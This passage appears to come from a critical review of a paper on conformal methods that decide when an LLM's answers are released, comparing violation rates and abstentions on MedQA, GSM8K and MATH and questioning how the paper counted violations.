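Several methods with fixed thresholds exceeded the target error in every run of a test. On MedQA, with a target of 20 percent, Learn then Test and conformal factuality, another offline method, exceeded it in all ten runs of each shifted order. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in every run of two GSM8K tests, with a final error of 14.6 percent in one of them. None of these methods has any guarantee for such streams.

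Conformal Selective Acting had no violations, but it released no answers in nine of the tests. Most of these refusals were probably unavoidable because the model gets 31.5 percent of the MedQA questions wrong, and the method also found no usable threshold at 5 or 10 percent in the main experiments. The paper's abstract still calls it the only method that both avoids violations and releases answers in every setting.

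Khosravi and Huo's violation counts also need careful reading. Their main tests exclude the first 500 released answers, which the hospital's contract would cover. A separate experiment on MATH updated the model during the run and set a target error of 40 percent. Conformal Selective Acting's running error reached 57.7 percent, but they counted no violation because the theorem permits some slack. Yet they counted violations in 12 of 20 runs for a fixed threshold whose running error never exceeded 44.4 percent. It is hard to see how the same criterion could produce both counts.

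*Adaptive conformal inference*, which moves the threshold a small step after each result, failed in most runs of the shift tests. It aims to control only the long-run average, so it can exceed the target for long periods. In the transfers between datasets in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, it failed as often as fixed thresholds did at all seven step sizes tested. But the update rule printed in that paper makes the system answer more readily after an error, so the failures may come from moving the threshold the wrong way. On the same transfers, a betting monitor that saw the loss on every question approved no threshold. On other streams where the target was achievable, the monitor answered 65 to 97 percent of questions.
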